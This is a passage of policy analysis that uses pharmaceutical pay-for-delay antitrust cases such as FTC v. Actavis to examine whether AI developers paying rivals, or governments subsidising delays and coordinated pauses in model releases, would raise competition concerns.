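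Such a deal can be profitable for both companies. Suppose a company earns $100 million a year from a brand-name drug without competition. If a rival starts selling a generic version, the price falls, and the company earns $30 million a year while the rival earns $20 million. The company can instead pay the rival $40 million a year to stay out of the market. The company then keeps $60 million, so both earn twice what they would by competing, and patients pay for these gains through higher prices.

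The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued, and in June 2013 the Supreme Court ruled five to three that the case could go ahead. UNCTAD's *Federal Trade Commission v. Actavis Inc* (2020) explains that the Court told judges to assess such payments under the "rule of reason", weighing a deal's effects on competition against its justifications, rather than treat them as immune from antitrust law or presumptively illegal. In a passage quoted in Cooley's *The US Supreme Court allows antitrust suits against reverse payment settlements*, the Court reasoned that a large unexplained payment suggests that the companies want to keep prices high and share the proceeds.

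A leading AI developer that paid a rival to postpone a model would be doing something very similar. The delay might make the public safer, as the developer would claim, but it would also help the developer keep customers who would otherwise have switched. *Actavis* doesn't settle whether a lower risk of catastrophe would justify the deal. By analogy, a payment that only covered the rival's extra safety testing would be easier to defend than one that gave the rival a share of the leader's profits.

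If the government also subsidised the delay, it might be paying for a deal that the companies wanted anyway. In the drug example, they gain a combined $50 million a year before any subsidy. For AI, officials would need to know how much of the delay was caused by the subsidy and how much by the profits from reduced competition, and the companies would have a strong incentive to talk only about safety.

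Developers could agree to pause without paying each other. *Coordinated Pausing* describes a scheme in which a developer stops certain work if its model fails tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers are told and stop related work too. They resume once suitable precautions are in place. The simplest version is voluntary and relies on public pressure. But competitors that agree to hold back products can face antitrust questions even without payments. A company that is behind might also welcome a failed test that stops the leader.

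It would be safer for the government to make the payments itself and offer every developer the same published terms. Unlike Solvay, the government doesn't profit from keeping a competitor out of the market. Customers might still pay higher prices while all the developers held back, so the government would have to count that cost along with the subsidy.
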